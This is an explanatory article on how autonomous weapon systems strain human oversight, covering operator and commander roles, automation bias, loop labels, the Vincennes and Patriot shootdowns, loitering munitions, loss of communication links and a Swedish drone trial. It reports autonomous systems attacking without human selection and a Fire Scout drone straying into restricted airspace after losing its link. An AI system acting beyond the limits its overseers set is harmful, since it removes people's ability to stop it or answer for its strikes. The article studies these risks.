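# How stand-alone, cooperative and distributed autonomous military systems complicate human oversight

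## What is human oversight of a weapon, and who exercises it?

Human oversight of a weapon means knowing what the weapon is doing and being able to change or stop it. Autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, make both harder. Earlier guided weapons mostly struck targets that a person had chosen shortly before. Newer systems can search on their own, divide work among themselves, or spread sensing and striking across many units, and armed forces are reorganising around them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a US autonomous warfare command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

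At least two people share oversight of a weapon. The operator activates the system, then monitors or directs it during the mission. The commander authorises the mission, sets its purpose and limits, and answers for its conduct. The US Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

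### One mission, two people

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical mission that shows why the distinction matters. In it, aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks. A brigade launches a group of drones against the formation twenty minutes later, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive.

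An operator watching a screen at that moment would see single vehicles under trees instead of the planned column, and some of them may never have belonged to it. The commander who approved the strike is elsewhere, busy, and still has the column in mind. Just Security finds it unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt the tanks one at a time, and equally unclear how the commander would answer for an unlawful strike that followed. The operator has more current information but may lack the authority to redefine the target, and the commander who has that authority may not know that anything has changed.

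The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to break off an engagement or ask the operator for more input if it cannot finish within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. But tanks can scatter without leaving the approved area, and that won't make the weapon stop unless someone programmed in a limit on scattering beforehand.

### Awareness and intervention

Oversight has two parts, awareness and intervention, and a person can have either one without the other.

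Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a failure of awareness from his own service. In August 2009 he was leading a US Ranger platoon in eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His radios worked and he had full authority to hold fire, but nothing he saw or heard gave him a reason to. No autonomous weapon was involved. Ramos concludes that people must keep making the lethal decisions in close ground combat. The episode could support the opposite conclusion almost as well, since an experienced leader with several agreeing sources still made the wrong decision. Ramos acknowledges that software able to flag contradictions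 between sensor feeds might have changed the outcome.

An operator may also know enough to call off an attack but be unable to do so, because the radio link has broken or the attack is too far along. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles over an area before diving on its target, gave up control for the final dive, according to Just Security. If the munition no longer accepts an abort command at that point, an operator who notices a child beside the target cannot stop the strike.

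A working stop button also doesn't help much if nobody is paying attention. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) complains that a kill switch its owner never touches would satisfy the standards states are discussing. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Musco Eklund (2020) compared the definitions of control that states and campaign groups had proposed. These included, as separate elements, understanding the weapon, understanding the environment, and supervising with the ability to intervene. The parties disagreed on whether an operator must always be able to cancel an attack.

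The distinction between a weapon and its environment deserves more attention than it gets. The Pentagon directive requires the operator's interface to provide clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These requirements concern the weapon, but Ramos's error concerned the environment. He knew well enough what his men's weapons were doing but was wrong about the mountainside.

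### What it takes to be aware

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) applies these levels to people working with groups of robots. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* describes them in military terms as detecting a possible target, classifying it as friend or enemy, and assessing the threat. For example, someone watching a road at dusk through a drone's camera might notice a truck, work out that it carries enemy ammunition rather than farm produce, and realise that it will be passing a school at about the time a missile fired at it would land.

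An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Ramos's platoon perceived a great deal, but people seem to have misinterpreted the movement. A distant commander usually gets even the perception second-hand, through an operator's report or a software-generated map.

An autonomous machine is one more thing a person must be aware of. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework*, a 2026 article on human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation, argues that a pilot flying alongside autonomous aircraft must also understand the aircraft's current mode, limits, planned next actions and level of confidence.

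Researchers can measure operators' awareness fairly directly, but only in simulation. In the usual method, which Hussein and Abbass describe, they freeze a simulated mission at random moments, ask the operator what is going on, and compare the answers with the truth. In a real attack, the questions would interrupt the mission, and nobody would have the correct answers to compare with the operator's. The results are therefore better evidence of how aware operators are in simulators than in war.

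### Supervisory control and automation bias

A person who steers a drone with a joystick exercises direct control, while a person who gives it a goal and monitors its progress exercises supervisory control. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* traces the shift from direct to supervisory control through decades of automation. It cites Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that the operator of an automated system is left with two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over.

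*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) explains that supervision demands less constant attention, so one person can handle several machines with less fatigue and a better view of the context. Hussein and Abbass cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple robot swarms, left to themselves, did better than people who controlled the robots' individual actions. In the same experiments, people were better at adapting to unstructured environments. This combination is awkward for a military because battlefields are highly unstructured and the supervisor is there mainly for situations the machine cannot handle.

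Supervisors are also badly placed to catch those situations. Verbruggen notes that supervising makes people bored and inattentive, and that a person who has to take over in an emergency first needs time to work out what state the machine is in. Human-factors researchers call this disengagement being "out of the loop." In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley describes the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over successfully. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* adds that intelligent agents able to function independently may make the problem worse. People may not mind knowing less about what a system is doing. In one experiment that Hussein and Abbass cite, participants preferred highly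 autonomous robot teammates even though they knew less about the team's activities as autonomy rose.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and discount evidence against it, can affect even an alert operator. Hussein and Abbass describe a study of emergency evacuation in which participants followed a robot's directions even when it led them to the exit by a roundabout route. In targeting, the worry is that an operator who sees a vehicle boxed and labelled "hostile" on a screen will approve the strike because the machine marked it. A commander reading a machine-generated list of targets could make the same error. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision in combat into rubber-stamping. Both pressures are well documented, but an evacuation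 experiment cannot show that they have that effect in combat. Operators can also make the opposite error and reject good advice because they distrust the machine.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly classifies weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. The third label, human out of the loop, applies to robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction", according to a definition quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026). Just Security loosely matches the first two labels to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

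The labels are handy but are a poor guide to the quality of control. The Altius, a drone made by the US defence company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. Either label can apply to the same aircraft, depending on its settings and its users' rules.

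A label such as "in the loop" also leaves out what the person knows and how long they have to decide. An operator in the loop who approves a strike every few seconds from a thumbnail image may exercise less judgment than one on the loop who has studied the area all morning and is watching a single weapon. The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is better on timing because it requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", whereas "on the loop" sets no deadline. The labels usually describe only one person and omit the commander, who may have set the area, duration and permitted targets hours earlier.

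Critics question how much a human's presence in the loop matters. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) questions whether the mere presence of an authorising human should count as the central safeguard. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that forces can permissibly use even some weapons that no human supervises at the time of attack. His argument does not address how much control anyone has, but if he is right, the fact that a weapon is "out of the loop" does not settle whether its use is ethical. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, meanwhile, several states want binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

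### Autonomous at what?

Autonomy is a property of a machine's individual functions, such as navigating, finding objects, choosing among them or deciding when to fire. Some of the confusion comes from treating it as a property of the whole machine. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected a system called Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites it as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field. But a gun that aims itself and waits for a marine to shoot is automatic in several functions and leaves the decision to fire to a person.

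Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank selected targets, time the shot and home in, provided an operator still decides which individual targets or specific groups it may attack.

In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators performed some functions and automation performed others, so whether the attack was autonomous depends on which function is meant. *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025) reports that operators tasked and launched more than a hundred drones, while automation handled navigation, timing and keeping the drones out of each other's way. Yamada and Schaefer disclose that they both work for companies that sell autonomy to the military. Just Security's account adds that operators picked the final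 target groups on their screens, and that a drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio signal.

Hussein and Abbass also distinguish automation, which is what a machine can do, from autonomy, which is how much freedom people give it. The Altius is capable of more than its users reportedly allow it to do. The danger lies in the opposite mismatch, when people give a machine more freedom than its capability warrants and so rely on it past its limits.

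### Alone, cooperating or distributed

Autonomous systems also differ in how they relate to one another.

A stand-alone platform carries out its mission without coordinating with other machines. Russia's V2U, a munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, can reportedly use onboard sensors and software to find, select and attack a target where jamming has cut off radio control. Any success or failure occurs within a single machine, which may be out of contact with its operators.

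Cooperative platforms exchange information and adjust to one another to complete a shared task. For example, according to Just Security, Altius drones running on Anduril's Lattice software can recognise and track targets and coordinate as hunters and killers, in teams that the company places under a single operator.

A distributed system divides sensing, deciding and acting among several machines, so no single machine needs to have all the information. Just Security expects weapons to become parts of a larger mesh of connected platforms. In such a mesh, one drone might detect a vehicle, software elsewhere might match it to a target list, and another machine might fire. An operator watching only the machine that fires would not see the target being chosen.

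These categories overlap. An Altius team in which one aircraft finds the target and another strikes it is both cooperative and distributed, and a drone that loses contact with its team may have to operate as a stand-alone platform.

"Swarm" is a less clear term, because people use it for almost any large number of drones. *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says there is no agreed definition and sets no minimum size, so in theory two robots would be enough. It does require the robots to coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Verbruggen also requires coordination, and calls an attack by many weapons without internal coordination a "proto-swarm". A hundred missiles that each fly to their own programmed coordinates are therefore a salvo rather than a swarm. It is harder to say whether Spiderweb qualifies as a swarm, because drones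 can avoid each other either by communicating or by following a timetable written in advance.

The difference between a salvo and a swarm affects both the commander and the operator in the tank mission. In a salvo, the commander can see from the plan which weapon is meant for which target, and these assignments don't change after launch. Members of a swarm may reassign targets in flight, while the operator directs them mainly as a group. UNIDIR considers direct control of the individual units counterproductive and most likely impossible.

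With earlier guided weapons, the choice of target, the launch and the strike usually happened within a short time, so what the operator could see had little time to diverge from what the commander had approved. When stand-alone, cooperative and distributed systems replace these weapons, how much can the commander and the operator still know after launch, and can either of them act on it in time?

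## How much oversight did earlier smart weapons allow?

Armed forces have used guided weapons since the Second World War, and with many of them, operators could not call off the attack after launch. Guided munitions nevertheless became the normal way to bomb. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, put their share at 6 per cent of all munitions in the 1990–91 Gulf War and at 96 per cent of US strikes in Syria in 2014. Most of these weapons had very little time or room to do anything the person launching them had not expected.

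### Bombs and missiles

Laser-guided bombs, first used in combat in the Vietnam War, steer towards a spot of laser light that someone in an aircraft or on the ground keeps on the target. That person can normally see the target while the bomb falls, which usually takes less than a minute. Nobody can recall the bomb, but moving the laser spot may divert it towards empty ground if it still has enough height to turn.

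A homing missile carries a seeker that follows heat, noise or reflected radar waves. Some missiles accept new instructions in flight over a data link, while "fire-and-forget" missiles do not. Oversight also depends on when the seeker locks on. If it locks on before launch, the pilot knows which object it is following. If the target is still out of the seeker's range, the pilot fires the missile in the right direction, and the seeker later locks on to something that matches the expected signature. The pilot then has to assume that nothing else nearby has a similar signature.

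In both cases a person picked out a particular target shortly before the strike, and the weapon only had to reach it. Little can go wrong on the ground in half a minute. A car driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in that time, so whoever released the bomb could have looked over most of the traffic that might reach the target before the bomb landed. In nine hours the same car could cover 450 kilometres. A weapon that cannot be called off after release can therefore be fairly predictable if its flight is short, its search area is small and somebody has just looked at the target. It can still kill the wrong people if, for example, the pilot has mistaken a wedding party for a convoy.

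A few missiles loosened these limits. The crew launching a British Dual-Mode Brimstone can give it a search area instead of a target. The missile looks there for armoured vehicles, reportedly using high-resolution radar images to reject cars, buses and buildings. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it had no mode for a person to approve the target after launch, although a crew can choose to guide it with a laser. Before firing, the operator has to judge whether civilians or friendly forces might be inside the area. This is harder than recognising one tank, and a friendly armoured vehicle that enters after launch would presumably still fit the target profile.

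### Harpy

Israel took this much further with the Harpy, which drew on its experience in Lebanon in 1982, when it destroyed many air defences with decoy drones and radar-homing missiles. The Harpy flies to a preset area, switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions, circles, and dives on a radar that fits its instructions. If it doesn't find its preferred kind of target, it can switch to a secondary one. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but they don't choose the individual radar, and the original model has no mode that would let them.

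The Harpy's target profile is narrow. Few civilians operate air-defence radars, and the seeker cannot follow a radar that is switched off. But the signal does not show what stands next to the antenna, so the Harpy would attack a mobile radar parked beside a clinic just as it would one in a field. A later version, the Harpy NG, can stay airborne for nine hours, long enough for a radar crew to pack up and move several times.

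The United States, Britain and Germany also began developing loitering weapons that could attack autonomously, but none got past research and development. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting, and they report that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. Israel added an operator to the Harop, a successor that can also work without one. In the supervised mode, the operator watches through the weapon's sensors and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, either sending the weapon back to circling or ordering it to destroy itself. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when Harops hit six Armenian military targets, including a bus full of volunteers. The fully autonomous mode seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences.

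### Why air defence seemed manageable

Air-defence systems also select targets for themselves, and have done so for much longer. The United States built the first automatic one, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and at least 89 countries had such systems by 2017. These systems are automated so that they can react quickly. Britain's Rapier, for example, needs six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Crews can usually run these systems with a human either in the loop or on the loop.

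The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles at close range, shows why many people found this tolerable. Its software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. An anti-ship missile passes all three checks, while an airliner crossing overhead should fail at least one, without the software having to identify it as an airliner.

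The naval Phalanx's setting helps its operators oversee it as much as its software does. The gun defends one ship over a small area, and its operators are aboard. They know what waters they are in, can learn which airliners are due, and can switch the gun off. Land is more crowded, and the ground version engages only airborne projectiles, whereas the naval version can also fire at fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen link this difference to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

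These advantages shrink as range grows. Russia's S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage them up to 250 kilometres away, an area that may include several airports. Long-range systems therefore use data on civilian flight paths to mark out zones where it is safe to fire, and they query aircraft electronically with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. A correct coded reply identifies a friend, but a missing reply proves very little, because neither an enemy nor a friend with a broken transponder will send one.

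### Whose intentions does the automation carry?

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers, and Patriot, the US Army's mobile missile-defence system, both combine radar, computers and interceptor missiles. A ship's commander can tailor Aegis to the mission through settings, which the Navy calls doctrine, that determine how the system treats different kinds of tracked objects. Crews reserve its fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Patriot's crews have fewer modes to choose from, and the rules its software uses to classify radar detections are largely preset.

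In *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre sees this as a difference in whose intentions the automation carries out. In his view, Aegis does what the captain and crew have decided they want in their present waters, while a Patriot battery depends more on the judgment of designers and programmers who worked years earlier and never saw the battlefield. If he is right, a fast automatic response can still reflect a commander's judgment, but only if the commander set it up and understands it. Each system has had an accident that can be used to test this view.

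### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the event almost second by second.

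Iran Air Flight 655 left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The USS Vincennes detected it on radar at once, 47 nautical miles away, and the ship's missiles hit it about seven minutes later. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the plane. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

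The tapes show that the airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew told Rogers it was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed. The first mistake came from the IFF equipment, which required the operator to adjust the range setting by hand to keep interrogating a moving aircraft. He left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered instead, and that the weather that day had carried its signal unusually far. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large display.

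After that, a petty officer who was sure he was looking at an F-14 began calling out a falling altitude, although his console would have shown it rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit a story they already have in mind. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at his own console, and the large displays Rogers used could not show altitude in real time. One officer did stand up and say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

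No one outside the ship corrected the crew's mistake either. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two crew members recalled identifying the aircraft as a scheduled airliner and telling the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing it. Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed to the engagement on condition that the crew first warn the aircraft. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the crew's reports. The *Vincennes* broadcast repeated warnings, but they did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with his climb to monitor the distress frequency.

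Fogarty found no negligence. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and he issued the adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one more fact would have settled the matter with so little time left, and the defence secretary had the censure withdrawn. Crowe was not a neutral judge, since he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. But his argument is more troubling than Crist's, because it implies that accurate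 reports might not have saved the airliner either.

The accident only partly supports Scharre's reading. The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" set, so that automation was restrained. The missiles launched because Rogers turned a key. Some of his tailoring also made things worse, because he had rearranged his watch team for the Gulf, placing his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him and leaving an inexperienced one in that officer's usual post. Investigators concluded that this removed a double check, and that the petty officer's misreadings had more influence because he saw the leader above him as weak.

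Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, this time the machine made the error and passed it on to its crew. On 22 March 2003 the software of a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and the battery destroyed the aircraft. Another battery's software later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and that battery shot it down. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

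The Tornado's IFF had failed without the crew knowing, so it gave no valid reply when the battery interrogated it. The battery's software wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile, and a symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the operators. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the operators followed the correct procedures, and three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. Rogers had about as little time, but his software had held the correct information.

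The classification rules were very broad because the programmers had written them to cover missiles from around the world. This fits Scharre's account of Patriot well. In Hansard (2004), the minister named the rules and the failed IFF among several contributory factors. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its board of inquiry added the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, crew training and "autonomous" battery operation. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without contact with the wider air-defence network, not that it fired by itself. FlightGlobal reported that the newly trained crew was cut off because vital communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf.

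The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in its inquiry into Patriot's performance that the system was poorly matched to the war. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days they faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties. The Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a classifier that made one error in a million observations would then be expected to produce a few false alarms, each of which would look to the crew like a real missile. Patriot units fired at all nine missiles, and none did any damage. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculated that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent,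 were against friendly aircraft.

Hawley, an Army researcher who studied the shootdowns at a general's request, traced them to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training. Crews practised rote drills in a culture that prized "trusting the system without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also reported an Army briefing's finding that, after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

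Ding (2024) instead blames the malfunction on a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. He makes a related argument about the *Vincennes*. His explanation is partly compatible with Hawley's, which also begins with the designers, though the two disagree about what a well-trained crew could have achieved. A crew that knew about the classification problem might have doubted the symbol on its screen, but with its links down and no IFF reply, it would have had little to check the symbol against.

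The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would have been sound advice for a Patriot crew in 2003. It would also have made Patriot more like the *Vincennes*, where people had control and talked one another into a mistake. More control helps only if operators also get better displays, independent information and practice in doubting what they hear.

### Problems older than the new systems

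Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, judge the whole record more harshly. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, examined four involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft, and concluded that automation had left crews with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, states have quietly come to accept this as normal. Their detailed cases are all failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often supervision works. An assessment of the record should also count the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003.

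Still, several of the problems that critics associate with newer weapons already existed when one crew supervised one system from a known position. Crews had too little time to resolve a contradiction and trusted either the software or one another too readily, and Less had to approve an attack based on a description he could not verify. Patriot's target profile suited a different war, and a battery that lost its communications kept the authority to fire. Both crews could still hold fire until the moment of launch, at some risk to themselves. The Harpy's users gave up that chance when they launched it, before anyone knew which radar it would find.

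| Weapon | Who chose the target | Time acting alone | Area | What the operator saw | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | A person, who marked one point | Usually under a minute | Around the laser spot | The target itself | No recall; moving the laser might divert it |
| Homing missile | A person, in most cases | Usually seconds to minutes | The seeker's field of view | The target, or only its expected position | Only if it had a data link |
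| Phalanx | Software, within the crew's limits | Seconds per engagement | Close around the ship | Radar tracks and the ship's surroundings | Yes, by override or switching off |
| Aegis and Patriot missiles | Crew or software, depending on the mode | Usually under a few minutes after launch | Tens of kilometres or more | Symbols, track data and colleagues' reports | Yes before launch, if the crew doubted the track in time |
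| Harpy (original) | Software, from a kind of target set in advance | For as long as it circled; up to nine hours in the later Harpy NG | A preset search zone | No individual target before launch | No |

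## What can people know about a platform operating alone?

Even a machine operating alone can leave its operator and commander knowing very little. Once it is out of sight, they know what they told it to do, what the area looked like before launch, and whatever it has reported since. In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) write that guns like the Phalanx cause less concern because they have a fixed position, nearby users and simple targets. A drone sent to search for vehicles has none of these advantages.

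### Time, area and target

The longer a weapon can stay in the air, the more outdated the commander's information can become, and long endurance no longer requires a large aircraft. In the summer of 2026, the US Army flew a battery-powered drone for more than eight hours and about 300 miles, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). The drone struck nothing and landed safely. A munition with the same endurance, launched in the early morning against vehicles that a scout saw at dawn, could still be searching in mid-afternoon.

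A wide search area has a similar effect. An operator can identify most of what is at a crossroads through a drone's camera. Nobody can do that for a whole district, so the commander has to rely on what is usually there, such as how many lorries use the roads on a weekday. Those patterns change in a war, often because of the fighting itself. For example, a bombardment can, within an hour, fill an empty road with families leaving town.

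How much people can know about what a weapon will hit also depends on how its instructions describe the target. An order to hit the command vehicle behind a particular mill refers to one object, while a target profile for vehicles of that type covers every object in the search area whose sensor readings are similar enough. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by the British campaign group Article 36, quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as saying that the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". Article 36 adds that civilian vehicles may resemble the military ones the weapon is meant to find.

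Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace this to how the weapons work. The surroundings trigger the attack, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where at the moment of activation. A change in the surroundings after launch can therefore change the attack. If soldiers abandon a truck and villagers load it with their furniture, the truck still fits the weapon's target profile, so the weapon could still strike it.

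### When the platform goes quiet

Regular radio contact could make up for much of this, but a platform may lose contact or go without it on purpose. An enemy can jam the link, a hill can block it, or the platform can fly out of range. Transmitting also reveals the sender's position, so a commander may prefer a platform that stays silent. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* reports that in July 2026 the Stockholm company showed journalists a half-kilogram interceptor with an optional data link. Radio silence is fairly easy to accept in that case because the interceptor attacks other drones and presumably flies only briefly.

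When a platform stops transmitting, the operator can't tell why without another source, such as a second drone or troops nearby. Its signal may be jammed or its antenna broken, or it may have crashed or been shot down. If it is a munition that destroys itself in the attack, the silence may also mean that the mission succeeded.

A machine that loses its communications link follows instructions written before launch. Designers can make it turn back, circle, land or carry on. A remotely piloted weapon usually can't pick a new target without its link, because its operator can no longer choose one. An autonomous weapon can continue without the link, as Russia's V2U reportedly does.

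The instructions can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter on a test flight from Maryland, lost its control link and flew about 23 miles, entering restricted airspace around Washington. It should have turned back automatically, so anyone relying on that instruction would have been wrong about where it was. Operators regained control after about half an hour, and the Navy blamed a software fault.

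### How information ages

If a platform moves at 100 km/h and its operator last heard from it 30 minutes ago, it may be anywhere within 50 km of its position at last contact. That circle covers about 7,850 square kilometres (π × 50²), roughly three times the area of Luxembourg. The area grows with the square of the time, so after an hour without contact it would be about 31,400 square kilometres.

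An operator who knows the planned route can narrow down the platform's location, provided the platform has kept to the route. Confining it to a box of 5 by 5 km is more reliable. The uncertain area is then 25 square kilometres, more than 300 times smaller, however long the platform is out of contact. But this only works if the platform measures its position correctly. If it navigates by satellite and an enemy sends it false signals, it may leave the box while its readings still place it inside.

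Even when the box works perfectly, the operator knows only where the platform is to within a few kilometres, not who has entered the box since the last contact. If a road across the box carries 200 vehicles an hour at 50 km/h, and each takes six minutes to cross, about 20 are inside at any moment. After 30 minutes without contact, 100 more have driven in, and the 20 that were there at the last contact have left, unless they stopped. The operator therefore knows nothing about the traffic now in front of the platform.

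A smaller box would locate the platform more precisely, but it would help less with tracking traffic, because vehicles would cross it even faster. To know which vehicles are in the box, the operator needs recent information about the ground, which might come from a scout or another aircraft instead of the platform. But if the platform can't receive messages, the operator may learn that a bus has stopped in the box and be unable to alert the platform.

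### At sea and under water

Unmanned boats and submarines are mostly slower than aircraft, but they may go much longer without reporting. An underwater vehicle that travels at 5 km/h and has been silent for half an hour is somewhere within an area of about 20 square kilometres. After a day of silence, it may be anywhere within 120 km of its last reported position. That area is about 45,000 square kilometres, nearly six times the size of the aircraft's circle.

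Satellite links reach most of the world's oceans, so when an uncrewed surface vessel is silent for a long time, the cause is usually a deliberate decision, enemy action or a fault. These vessels can already operate for very long periods. By early 2019, the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an unarmed vessel 40 metres long, had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with nobody aboard except during short visits by technicians from an escort ship. People could also monitor the vessel from the escort ship, which might not be possible on a combat mission.

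Underwater vehicles are normally out of contact. Seawater absorbs most radio waves within a short distance, so vehicles have to communicate by sound while submerged. Sound carries little data and travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A message to a vehicle 15 km away and its reply would take about 20 seconds in total, and an enemy might hear either. The vehicle can come up and raise an antenna, but that also exposes it to detection.

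Satellite navigation doesn't work at depth either. Between fixes the vehicle estimates its position from its own movements, and the errors add up. An error of half a per cent of the distance travelled would put it 500 metres off after 100 km. Any boundary drawn for it on a chart needs a margin to allow for this error.

The US Navy accepted a weapon on these terms during the Cold War. Its CAPTOR mine was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. It listened for submarines and released the torpedo with no further human input, long after the people who laid it had left. The draft text that states were discussing in Geneva in 2024 excluded mines from its description of autonomous weapons, although Article 36 notes that mines fit that description.

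### A trial in Sweden

In September 2026 several outlets reported that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target and bombed it. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, described drones that needed no human input or external communications. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, pointed out that the drone had relied on a human-drawn map.

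The flight took place in January 2026 over a snow-covered test range, according to InternetUA. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by but did not step in, and the radio link stayed up throughout. This fits Downing's description if the drone didn't need the link to choose the target, which seems the most likely reading.

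The software came from Scaleout, a Swedish startup, and the drone belonged to ALMA, a project of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to build cheap autonomous attack drones, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами*. NATO was less involved than "NATO-backed" suggests. Its innovation accelerator selected Scaleout for a reconnaissance project in February 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). That supported the company but didn't make the strike a NATO test. InternetUA reports that BAE's press release about the event didn't mention the strike.

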